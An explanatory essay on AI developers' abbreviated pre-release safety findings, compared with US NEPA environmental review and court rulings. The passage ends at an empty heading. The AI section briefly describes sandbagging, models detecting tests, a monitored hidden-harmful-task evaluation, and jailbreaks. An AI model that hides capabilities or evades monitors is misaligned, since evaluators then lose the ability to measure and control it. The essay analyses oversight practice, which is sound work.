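# Short safety findings in place of full review before AI model releases

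## What a short safety finding is and what it replaces

A short safety finding is a brief, reasoned decision that a project or release poses no significant new risk, which lets the people responsible skip a full assessment. Government agencies in the United States have made such findings about mines, highways and pipelines since the 1970s. AI developers now make them too, typically when they release a smaller or cheaper model related to one they have already assessed.

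In October 2026, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had to decide how to assess Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model for high-volume work. It could repeat the dangerous-capability tests it had run weeks earlier on Claude Opus 5.5, its most capable general release, or run a few of them and reason from the stronger models' results. For chemical and biological weapons, it chose the shorter option. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that it ran only automated tests, leaving out those that need human experts and participants, because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier. It concluded that Haiku fell below its threshold for novel biological weapons because several stronger models had fallen below it and it estimated that Haiku was less capable than they were.

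That argument holds only if the verdict on the stronger models is sound and the new model reliably ranks below them. Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on part of a test in which models predict the properties of RNA sequences, which was evidence against that ranking. Anthropic gave the result little weight because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and to sustain long research tasks. Another evaluator might have consulted the experts after seeing that result.

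A single release can rest on a short finding for one risk and on new testing for another. The comparison covered only part of the release. A weaker model can still act in ways its developer did not intend, so Anthropic tested Haiku directly for its ability to carry out a hidden harmful task while under automated monitoring. In one test, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

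### What a full assessment contains

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most capable models a detailed template. They begin with threat scenarios, working out how the model could lead to harm for each of four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattack; harmful manipulation) and any others they identify.

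Testing follows, and its value depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. Poor prompting produces a low score that looks the same as a safe model's. Under the code, testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools customers would give it. They must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it has detected a test. They then attack the developer's safeguards, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) or further training that removes the refusals. Independent outside evaluators also run tests, unless an exception applies.

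The developer next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it has already written down. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to absorb errors in the tests and later gains in capability. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sends the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, a report with its justification for that judgment, the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

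The code's drafters consider "at least 20 business days" appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing the evaluations for most risks and test methods. That period doesn't include writing the report or finding outside evaluators, and for the latter the drafters mention a public call of another 20 business days. Much of the work can overlap, so the total can be shorter than the sum of these periods. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow its releases.

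A short check keeps some of the full review. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic kept automated biological tests, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety tests and their results. The company ran the tests on several snapshots of the model, including a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test, which is a cautious way to use tests that take little effort. It dropped expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

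Tests by human experts can decide a case. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 for novel weapons, the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and the company relied on its expert red teamers, who found that Opus struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-specialists missed. Their findings supported a reassuring verdict, but expert testing of another model could reveal a danger that the automated tests had not detected.

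### The terms of the decision

Screening sorts releases into those that need a full assessment and those that do not. The EU code provides for something similar. Developers run lighter tests, often automated, at set points in a model's life, and use the results to help decide whether to investigate further. These tests are in addition to the full assessment that the code requires before a model goes on the market. One company can use an automated test as a screen while another uses the same test as its only evidence, so a reader has to find out how each company used it.

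The significance threshold is the level of likely harm above which a full assessment becomes necessary. Developers usually define it in terms of capabilities, because they can measure those before release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known weapons. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as above CB-1 and below CB-2. Its clearance is therefore a mitigated finding, which holds only while the stated safeguards are in place and working. In this case, the safeguards are filters that block requests for weapons help.

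Every claim of "no new risk" also needs a baseline to compare the release with. For an AI model, this is usually a reference model, an earlier model that the developer has already accepted as safe enough. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 is better than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. But in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. Haiku 5.5 therefore appears to raise risk if the baseline is Haiku 4.5, but not if it is the far more capable Opus 5.5.

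A comparison of this kind clears a model only if the reference model was itself below the threshold. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determinations that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol did not, but that both models met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A screener could therefore take no reassurance about cyberattacks from Sol's lower self-improvement level.

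The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and what happens when the evidence is unclear. The EU code requires a full assessment before release by default, and a developer that wants a lighter review because its model is similar to an earlier one must justify that similarity. Anthropic's policy places the burden differently for one of its duties. The company must publish a new risk analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. When nobody can tell whether a model meets that condition, the EU default leads to more work, while Anthropic's rule can allow the company to keep relying on its old analysis.

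Screeners can mistakenly clear a risky release or send a harmless one to full assessment. The first error is far worse. Suppose a wrong clearance would do a thousand times as much damage as a full assessment costs, and the full assessment would have caught the problem. Then the short check is worth using only if it wrongly clears fewer than one release in a thousand. Developers can estimate the cost of a month of testing fairly well, but the damage from a wrong clearance is much harder to estimate.

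The full assessment does not catch everything either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A short finding that relies on the conclusion reached for a reference model repeats any such mistake.

### Exemptions, fast reviews and no review

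"Light-touch review" can mean several arrangements that deserve different amounts of trust. One is an exemption by category, in which a rule-maker decides in advance that a whole class of cases is normally harmless. US environmental law relies heavily on such exemptions. The Congressional Research Service, in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), explains that agencies keep lists of these classes, called categorical exclusions, and usually write no study for an action on the list unless circumstances are extraordinary. The EU code does this on a small scale by exempting a model from the commitment to guard models against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. In both settings, the official or developer mainly has to check whether the case belongs to the class.

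A short finding on an individual case requires more, because someone has to examine the particular project or model, gather some evidence about it and explain why that evidence is enough. Others can challenge the explanation, which is a large part of its value.

A full assessment done quickly also differs from a short finding, because it keeps every component and only shortens the schedule. The EU code lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still fit. It also lets them deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim version with their reasons for proceeding. Neither concession removes a test that the new model needs. Speed is also a poor way to tell the two apart, because the short study in US environmental law may run to 75 pages and take a year, far longer than the four weeks that the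 EU drafters have in mind for testing a frontier model.

Finally, there may be no review at all, sometimes because the law permits it and sometimes because nobody asked whether one was needed. NEPA, the 1969 statute behind US environmental review, does not cover actions that Congress has exempted or over which an agency has no discretion, and the EU code's safety chapter covers only models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Outsiders can't tell an unpublished finding from a missing one, so a reviewer should ask for a document that predates the release and identifies both the baseline and the evidence.

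### Arguments for and against short findings

Expert time is scarce. The EU code suggests that testers should have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a record of designing recognised evaluations, or three years of directly relevant work. Between 30 June and early October 2026, Anthropic released six distinct models. Evaluating them one after another, at 20 business days each, would have taken 120 business days in a period that contained about 70. Parallel teams could finish in time, but they would draw on the same small pool of virologists and security researchers, who would have less time for Opus if they also had to evaluate Haiku. The code accepts the principle behind this argument, which is that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and developers need not repeat assessments that remain appropriate.

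However, the party that gains from a faster release usually makes the finding. Anthropic ran most of the Sonnet 5 evaluations in-house, and its own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a model changes the company's risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people may well be careful. Anthropic published the awkward RNA result when it could have withheld it, and it treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities although it is not confident that they do.

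One company's good conduct is weak protection, though, and the rules give outsiders the least access where they would be most useful. Under the EU code, a developer that shows its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model no longer has to bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary of its report. The AI Office still receives the justification, but the exemption relies on the developer's own claim of similarity and removes the people best placed to notice if that claim is false. Saving expert time is a strong reason to shorten the review of small releases, but not to drop the outside reader, who costs far less than a month of testing.

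### Why environmental law, and where the comparison is weak

Environmental review under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has produced short findings for longer, in greater numbers and with more public argument than any other field. Federal agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year that fall under NEPA. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 95% or more go through categorical exclusions, about 4% get a short study called an environmental assessment, and 1% or fewer get a full environmental impact statement. Like AI developers, the agencies face the question of whether anyone can know, before doing the full study, that it would find nothing significant. Judges have spent five decades on disputes about the agencies' answers.

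Under NEPA, a public agency makes the decision, and opponents can challenge it in court, where a judge examines the agency's record and asks whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. That review is deferential, and plaintiffs have historically challenged fewer than 1% of the actions, but an official who writes a short finding still knows that a hostile lawyer may read it. Most AI developers don't have to write for such a reader. Bengio and colleagues observe that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The contrast with NEPA is weaker for the government's own projects, which the law also covers, because the agency that wants to build also makes the finding.

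A wrong short finding also has different consequences under NEPA and the EU code. NEPA is procedural, so an agency may still approve a project after learning from a full impact statement that it will do serious damage. A wrong short finding therefore deprives the agency and the public of information and a chance to change course. Under the EU code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable may not proceed until it has reduced that risk, so a wrong short finding can put a model on the market that the full assessment would have stopped. This is a reason to require stronger evidence from an AI developer than a US court requires from an agency.

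## How environmental agencies decide that a short review is enough

US agencies review proposals under NEPA in a fixed order, and most reviews end early. Officials first ask whether the law covers the proposal, then whether the proposal belongs to a class the agency has already judged harmless, and then whether a short study can rule out significant effects. They prepare the full study, an environmental impact statement (EIS), only if none of these steps ends the review.

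### Whether the law applies

NEPA covers "major federal actions", which include permits and grants as well as the government's own construction. Congress did not define the phrase until 2023. It now means an action "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility" (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026, *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?*). The definition excludes private projects with minimal federal funding or involvement (U.S. Code, *§ 4336e. Definitions*), although needing a federal permit can mean a project is covered after all. Under the U.S. Code, an agency also doesn't have to write a review document if its action is not a final decision or if preparing the document would clearly conflict with another law.

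The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, wants fewer projects to count as major federal actions. Its 2025 template for agency rules treats "major" and "federal action" as separate conditions, so a project could be plainly federal and still too minor for NEPA. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025) describes this reading as novel. Officials who use an exclusion must look for unusual hazards, but NEPA places no such duty on officials who decide that the law does not apply.

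### Categorical exclusions

Under the U.S. Code, an agency can use a categorical exclusion only after determining that the class of actions "normally does not significantly affect" the environment. The agency needs evidence for that determination, and a common form is a series of past assessments of similar projects that found no significant effects. The Council on Environmental Quality's older *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* describes ways to substantiate an exclusion and recommends that agencies review their lists of exclusions periodically.

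A new exclusion in Alaska has started an argument about how similar the past projects must be. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2026) excludes winter oil and gas exploration, including seismic surveys and drilling permits, from full review in a petroleum reserve of about 23 million acres. The department published a report to support the exclusion. In a statement carried by the Orlando Advocate's *Trump Administration Seeks to Exempt Oil and Gas Exploration*, opponents object that the department relied on old studies of other projects in ecologically different areas and took no public comment. The department's report may answer these objections, but a record of harmless projects supports an exclusion only for similar places and activities, and the reserve's land varies from coastal wetlands to mountain foothills.

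Since 2023, an agency has also been able to adopt an exclusion from another agency's list. It must consult the agency that wrote the exclusion, tell the public which exclusion it plans to use, and document the adoption. Congress writes some exclusions itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) surveys these.

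Even when a project belongs to an excluded class, officials must briefly check for "extraordinary circumstances", features that could make a normally harmless project harmful, such as an endangered species' habitat, a wetland or a historic site. If they find one that matters, the exclusion does not apply and the project needs an environmental assessment or an EIS. They must also consider the project as a whole. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court preliminarily blocked a golf course redesign that the government had split into two excluded pieces.

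### The environmental assessment and its two outcomes

If no exclusion applies, an agency prepares an environmental assessment (EA) when it foresees no significant effect or does not know whether an effect would be significant. The U.S. Code requires the EA to be a "concise public document" that sets out the basis for either a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) or a decision to prepare an EIS. The EA must also state the project's purpose and need. CEQ's former rules also required a discussion of alternatives and a list of the agencies and people consulted, but each agency's own procedures now determine how much of that is still required.

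The 2023 amendments limited the research agencies must do for these decisions. An agency may use any reliable data source, and it need not commission new scientific work unless that work is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and timing are reasonable. For a road through a well-studied valley, existing surveys may be enough. The rule is riskier where nobody has studied the hazard, because an agency must prepare an EIS only when a significant effect is "reasonably foreseeable". On the text alone, an agency need not prepare one for an effect that is still only possible after the assessment.

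In a FONSI the agency explains why it expects no significant effect, and the review ends there. An EIS must cover much more:

- the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, including harm that the agency could not avoid;
- a reasonable range of technically and economically feasible alternatives;
- the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

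An environmental impact statement (EIS) also requires more procedure than an environmental assessment (EA). *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents, describes the steps. The agency announces an EIS in the Federal Register, takes public comments, usually for 30 days, and finishes with a record of decision that identifies the alternatives and any required mitigation. An EA doesn't require the announcement or the early round of comments, and the agency can choose whether to release a draft. The public may therefore not see the evidence for a short finding until the agency has made that finding.

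### Findings that depend on safeguards

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), an agency can issue a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) when its assessment shows that it can avoid or mitigate any significant impacts. To issue such a mitigated finding, the agency must predict that somebody will carry out the safeguards and that they will work.

The statute contains no test for such a finding. CEQ supplied one in guidance in January 2011 and in rules in 2024. The rules were removed with the rest of its regulations in April 2025, but they are still a useful checklist for judging a promised safeguard.

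A safeguard has to be specific enough for an inspector to check. An inspector can check a ban on construction within half a mile of an active nest from March to July, but nobody could show that a contractor had broken a promise to "minimise disturbance to nesting birds". The agency also needs a reason to expect the safeguard to work at the proposed site, such as results from similar sites.

The 2011 guidance warned agencies not to commit to mitigation unless they could reasonably expect to have the resources to carry it out. The 2024 rules required a plan that explained how the agency or applicant would pay for the mitigation, named the people responsible for carrying it out and monitoring it, and set a timetable, a standard for compliance and the consequences of falling short. A mitigated FONSI also had to identify the enforceable requirement, usually a condition in a permit, lease or grant,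 and the agency's authority to enforce it.

The permit condition matters most when monitoring shows that a safeguard has failed. An agency that has already issued an unconditional permit may then have no decision left to reconsider. The permit should therefore state whether a failure leads to a halt to the work, a further measure or a new review.

### One power line through every step

Suppose the Western Area Power Administration, a branch of the Department of Energy that runs transmission lines in the western states, plans a new eight-mile line across farmland to join two substations. This is a major federal action because the agency would build, pay for and control the line. NEPA would not apply if a private company built the same line over private land with its own money and needed no federal permit.

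The Department of Energy has long excluded from full review new power lines of about 10 miles or less, and lines of about 20 miles or less within a corridor already disturbed by construction. An eight-mile line falls within these limits. Officials then check the route for protected habitat, wetlands and historic sites, and confirm that the line is not part of a larger project. If they find no problems, they end the review by recording the exclusion in a page or two.

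Now suppose the route crosses a marsh where whooping cranes, an endangered species, rest during migration. Cranes can die when they fly into wires. The line is still eight miles long and still belongs to the excluded class, but the risk to the cranes is an extraordinary circumstance that moves the project up to an EA.

Biologists would then examine bird counts and collision records, and consider routing the line around the marsh or hanging visible markers on the wires. If the evidence shows that the markers or the detour would keep collisions negligible, the agency can issue a mitigated FONSI, with the markers, their maintenance and a yearly search for dead birds as conditions of construction. If it shows that enough cranes would still die to affect a small population, the agency has foreseen a significant effect and must prepare an EIS. NEPA would still allow the agency to build the line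 afterwards, although the Endangered Species Act might prohibit it.

The outcome depends on whether someone looks at a migration map during the first brief check. An official who skipped the map could sign the exclusion in good faith, and no later step would correct the mistake.

### Shares, lengths and durations

The federal government has no central database of all NEPA reviews, so the overall shares below are historical estimates that the Congressional Research Service reported in 2025. The lengths for exclusions and assessments are page counts divided by file counts, both from Munikoti and colleagues. Their data cover documents collected up to October 2023 at the Department of Energy and May 2024 at the Bureau of Land Management, a large federal landowner. This method understates the length of any document that fills several files. The duration of an EIS comes from the *2024 Annual NEPA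 Report* by Nicholson, Danko and colleagues (2025).

| | Categorical exclusion | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews | 95% or more | about 4% | 1% or less |
| Length in practice | about 2 pages (Energy), 7 (Land Management) | about 72 pages (Energy), 25 (Land Management) | 661 pages on average, final versions, 2013–2018 |
| Page limit since 2023 | none | 75 | 150, or 300 if extraordinarily complex |
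| Time in practice | no comparable figures | no comparable figures | median 2.8 years, average 4.4 (2024) |
| Time limit since 2023 | none | 1 year | 2 years |

The page limits exclude citations and appendices, so a 75-page assessment can come with a much longer technical file. An agency that cannot meet a deadline may extend it, after consulting the applicant, for as long as it needs to finish. If the agency misses the deadline without extending it, the project's sponsor can go to court.

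*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka, 2026), an analysis for the Clean Air Task Force, found that 91% of energy-related federal actions went through exclusions. Larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get a closer review, which is how the system should work. The 2023 page limits were associated with a modest fall in the length of energy EISs.

Agencies are also writing fewer full statements than in 2015. Nicholson and colleagues counted 221 drafts and finals in 2024, up from 162 in 2023 but down from 381 in 2015. They also report that slightly over half of the statements completed in 2024 met the two-year limit, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2.8 years. The median is the safer figure because it is calculated from the number of days each statement took.

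### The dispute over delay

Reformers point to the longest reviews. Thomas and colleagues, who are lawyers, write that an EIS for a complex and unlucky project can take 15 years or more. They describe a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah for which the agency wrote a 600-page statement with 3,000 further pages of analysis. An appeals court found the statement inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025. Plaintiffs file more than 100 NEPA cases a year, and their article cites a Breakthrough Institute study that found an average delay of 4.2 years for challenged projects. Reformers say agencies write ever longer documents because they expect to defend them in court.

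The law's defenders reply that such cases are rare. Behimer and Courchesne write in *NEPA Without CEQ* that agencies do not prepare an EIS for most projects, and that NEPA, being procedural, does not dictate what they decide. The historical shares in the table support the first claim, and plaintiffs challenge very few actions.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the reformers count large railways, mines and transmission lines, while the defenders count every action, including ones as small as resurfacing a car park. A long delay to 1% of actions can be very costly if that 1% includes most of the big projects. But such delays are weak evidence that short reviews take too long, because nobody has comparable data on how long assessments take.

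Some reformers want to turn many assessments into exclusions. rebuilding.tech's *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy* claims that 95–99% of assessments end in a FONSI, and proposes that a class of projects should qualify for an exclusion once more than 70% of similar projects have received a FONSI. At that threshold, nearly three in ten of the past projects could have needed a full study. A FONSI is also a prediction, so the record does not show whether harm followed. Some projects may have received a FONSI only because the assessment led the agency to move a road or protect a stream, and an exclusion would remove that assessment. Under the proposal, agencies would still check for extraordinary circumstances and would document the standard safeguards that prevented harm in the past. This partly answers the objection, and measurements taken after construction would answer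 more of it.

Another way to save time is to study a whole programme once and then write shorter reviews for the projects within it. Zapatka found that the median assessment of this kind was faster than a full environmental impact statement, but that agencies rarely use the method for low-carbon energy. It suits projects that share their main effects, and each short review is only as good as the broad study it relies on.

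### The rules since 2025

From 1978 to 2025, regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) gave every federal agency a common procedure for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In November 2024, an appeals court panel concluded that CEQ had never had the authority to issue them. In January 2025, President Trump ordered CEQ to propose removing the regulations, and they ceased to apply on 11 April. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. NEPA itself remains in force, including the 2023 amendments. In the memorandum *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, CEQ's chairman, Scarlett (2025), encourages agencies to follow an attached template for their own procedures.

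The agencies have taken different approaches. Thomas and colleagues report that the Department of the Interior moved most of its procedures into a non-binding handbook, while the Department of Energy kept little in its regulations beyond its exclusions and emergency provisions. The Department of Agriculture merged seven sets of regulations into one, which it made final on 7 April 2026, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *USDA finalizes historic regulatory reform in National Environmental Policy Act final rule*. The department's 2025 version changed the definition of significance and dropped any requirement to consider cumulative effects. Guillén (2026) reports in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* that in June the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it calls "minor changes". The Department of Homeland Security published a draft on 18 November 2026, and Greene (2026)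 writes in *DHS NEPA Procedures* that the department expects to use exclusions more often.

The change on cumulative effects means that short findings can miss damage that several projects cause together. Ten short power lines across one migration route could together kill many birds, but an agency that no longer has to consider their combined effect could find each one harmless. Rules kept in an agency handbook are also easier for the next administration to rewrite, so a finding's author needs to record which version applied.

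Since 2025, project sponsors have also been able to pay a fee for a faster review. *42 U.S.C. § 4336f* sets the fee at 125% of the expected cost of preparing the document. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Section 112 of NEPA* explains that the sponsor sends the council a description of the project, and the council has 15 days to quote the fee. The agency must then finish an assessment within 180 days of payment, or an EIS within a year of announcing it. The sponsor may prepare the document itself, under the agency's supervision. The law firm Allen Matkins notes that an earlier version of the bill would also have shielded these reviews from the courts, but Congress removed that part. The fee doesn't change the required analysis, but the tight deadline creates a risk, especially when the sponsor, who wants the approval, also writes the first draft.

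Congress may go further. The Senate passed a permitting bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. In early December, Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) described its prospects in the House as uncertain. The text that negotiators agreed in September, before later amendments, would have exempted work within existing rights of way from NEPA unless it involved major modifications, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Under that text, NEPA would no longer require a check for cranes if the power line through the marsh were a modest upgrade within an existing right of way.

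### Screening in the EU and California

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, which dates from 2011 and was last substantially amended in 2014, sorts projects by type and size. Annex I lists projects that always need a full assessment, including overhead power lines of at least 220 kilovolts that run for more than 15 kilometres. Annex II lists types of project that may need one, including shorter or lower-voltage overhead lines. To decide which Annex II projects need a full assessment, national authorities examine them case by case, set thresholds in advance, or do both.

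In a case-by-case screening, the developer describes the project, its location and its likely effects. The authority then applies the criteria in the directive's Annex III, which cover the project's size and its combination with other projects, the sensitivity of the place, and the scale, probability, duration and reversibility of the impact. The authority normally has 90 days to decide. It must publish its main reasons under those criteria, even when it decides that no assessment is necessary. In that case, it must also list any protective measures the developer offered that helped avoid an assessment. An outsider can therefore see which criterion decided the case and which promises the result depends on. By contrast, a US exclusion may leave only a two-page form in an agency's files. The weak point in the European design is the national threshold, because officials may never apply the criteria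 to a project that falls below it.

California's Environmental Quality Act covers state and local decisions and favours full review more strongly. If no exemption applies, the agency prepares an initial study, usually using a standard checklist of environmental topics. It may issue a negative declaration, the state's counterpart to a FONSI, only if there is no substantial evidence that the project may have a significant effect. If the study identifies such an effect but the developer agrees to changes that would clearly remove it, the agency can issue a mitigated negative declaration with a monitoring programme. The developer must agree before the document goes out for public comment, so that people can judge the safeguards as well as the project. In every other case, the agency must prepare an environmental impact report.

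The word "may" makes a large difference when experts disagree. Suppose one qualified biologist presents good evidence that the power line could kill a significant number of cranes, and the agency's own biologists present good evidence that it would not. A federal agency can weigh the two, explain why it prefers its own staff's analysis and issue a FONSI, but a California agency would have to prepare the full report. California's rule catches more mistaken findings but also sends more harmless projects into long reviews. In June 2025 the state's legislators responded to these reviews by exempting many urban housing projects from the act.

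## How courts test a short environmental finding

If the power line through the marsh goes ahead on a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), opponents can ask a federal court to set the finding aside. They sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to US agency decisions, because NEPA itself gives no right to sue. The judge decides only whether the agency had adequate grounds, when it made the finding, for expecting the wires to kill an insignificant number of cranes.

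### What a judge asks

Judges commonly ask four questions about a short environmental finding. Did the agency identify the relevant environmental concerns? Did it take a "hard look" at them, which means gathering the important evidence and addressing any that contradicted its conclusion? Did it give convincing reasons for calling the effects insignificant? If the project would have done significant harm without safeguards, did the agency show that the safeguards make the harm insignificant?

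Judges cannot overturn the finding just because they would have weighed the evidence differently. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the grounds for intervening in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007). A court may reject a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem, or contradicted its own evidence. It may also reject an explanation so implausible that a difference of expert opinion cannot account for it.

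### Effects outside the agency's control

A finding can pass this test even if it leaves out the effect its opponents care about most. In 1982 Congress stopped Mexican trucking companies from getting new permits to operate in the United States. The President announced in 2001 that he would lift the ban once the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which registers trucking companies, had written safety rules for them. Congress then barred the agency from processing Mexican applications until it had set those rules. In January 2002 the agency issued an environmental assessment of the rules and, the same day, a finding of no significant impact. The assessment covered the minor emissions and noise from extra roadside inspections, but not the pollution from the trucks that would enter the country.

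In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeals court's order for a full environmental impact statement. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the agency had to register any carrier that met the safety and financial requirements. It could not keep Mexican trucks out or regulate their exhaust. The trucks could not enter until the agency issued its rules, but the justices held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires a closer causal link. According to the official summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (2011), the Court also reasoned that the agency could not have acted on anything a full statement revealed.

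The assessment never measured the trucks' effect, so the ruling does not mean that they were harmless. Anyone who relies on a short finding therefore has to check which effects it covers as well as what it concludes. An AI developer could rarely use the same defence, because it can usually delay or restrict its own release.

The challengers also argued that the agency should have considered other ways to reduce pollution. They lost that argument because they had not proposed any alternatives in their comments on the draft rules. Critics must normally raise an objection while the agency can still respond, unless the flaw is too obvious to need pointing out.

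### An exclusion that outran its evidence

After fires burned more than 8.4 million acres in 2000, the Forest Service decided to speed up the clearing of flammable vegetation from national forests. Its 2003 categorical exclusion covered thinning and logging on up to 1,000 acres per project and controlled burns on up to 4,500. To support the exclusion, the agency surveyed about 2,500 earlier projects and reported significant effects in only 12.

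The Ninth Circuit rejected the exclusion, although the survey looks like strong evidence for it. The agency had decided to create the exclusion before collecting the data, and the official who requested the data wrote that the data would go towards "supporting a categorical exclusion". The report did not explain what had made the 12 projects harmful, so the exclusion contained nothing to keep similar projects out. The challengers also argued that most of the surveyed projects had been subject to protective measures, which the exclusion did not require. If they were right, the survey was weak evidence about projects without such measures.

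The Forest Service conceded that it had not analysed the projects' combined effects, although it expected to treat more than 1.2 million acres a year. The report described damage to soil and water as local, temporary and minor. The judges answered that the damage might be neither local nor minor if several projects were close together. The exclusion did not limit the number of projects in one watershed, or the size or species of the trees that crews could cut. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and state agencies in Arizona and California had raised such concerns, and the Forest Service had not given them a reasoned answer.

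Judge Kleinfeld reluctantly agreed with the result. He thought that clearing brush near towns was common sense and doubted that it needed years of further research. But he found no support for his view in the government's brief, and the only support he found in the record was scattered remarks written after the agency's decision. He voted against the agency because a judge has to decide on the record.

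The court ruled only partly for the Sierra Club, rejecting its argument that an agency must write an environmental assessment or an EIS before creating any new exclusion. The agency needed only evidence that the excluded projects would not have significant effects, separately or together.

### Expert criticism that went unanswered

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil nearly 1,200 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe half a mile north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, where more than 4,200 people get their drinking water from the lake. The pipeline company needed an easement, or permission to cross federal land, from the US Army Corps of Engineers. In July 2016 the Corps issued a mitigated finding of no significant impact (FONSI), which relied on measures such as drilling the crossing deep beneath the lake.

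The Department of the Interior asked for an EIS, and the Army announced one on 18 January 2017. A new administration took office two days later, and the Corps granted the easement in February without the study. A district judge sent the analysis back for more work and, when the Corps had finished, still found it inadequate. The D.C. Circuit's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the Corps had left four criticisms unresolved:

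- The Corps said that the leak detection system would notice a rupture within seconds. A 2012 federal study had found that in 80% of incidents where this type of system was working, it was not the first to detect the leak. The Corps did not discuss the study.
- The Corps estimated the risk from industry-wide data. The operator had reported 276 incidents between 2006 and 2016, which the tribe's expert considered one of the weaker records in the industry.
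- The Corps said that ice would have a "mixed" effect on a clean-up. It did not estimate how much time crews would lose to cold, short days and frozen valves.
- For the worst case, the Corps allowed about 13 minutes to detect a leak, stop the pumps and close the valves. The tribes' experts expected hours, and in 2016 a slow leak on another of the operator's pipelines had lasted 12 days.

The Corps had replied at length to the tribes' objections, but the judges asked whether it had resolved the serious ones. They did not accept a general appeal to the agency's expertise. They compared the Corps's treatment of the operator's safety record to a regulator renewing a dangerous airline's certificate because airlines are safe on average. Anyone writing a finding can make the same mistake by relying on the average for a class when better evidence exists about the particular case.

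The Corps could have answered some of the objections with little work. It argued in court that nobody had a method for calculating winter delays. The judges said this might have been enough if the Corps had investigated the question during its review and reached that conclusion. It had not, and a court considers only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

The Corps also argued that a spill was very unlikely. The judges held that a low probability justifies skipping the full study only if the harm is "remote and speculative", or if its probability and severity together are small enough. Otherwise agencies could skip the study for nuclear plants and offshore wells, since they never approve one that they expect to fail. This part of the ruling is the most useful for AI, where the worst misuse is also improbable and extremely harmful.

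### What happens when an agency loses

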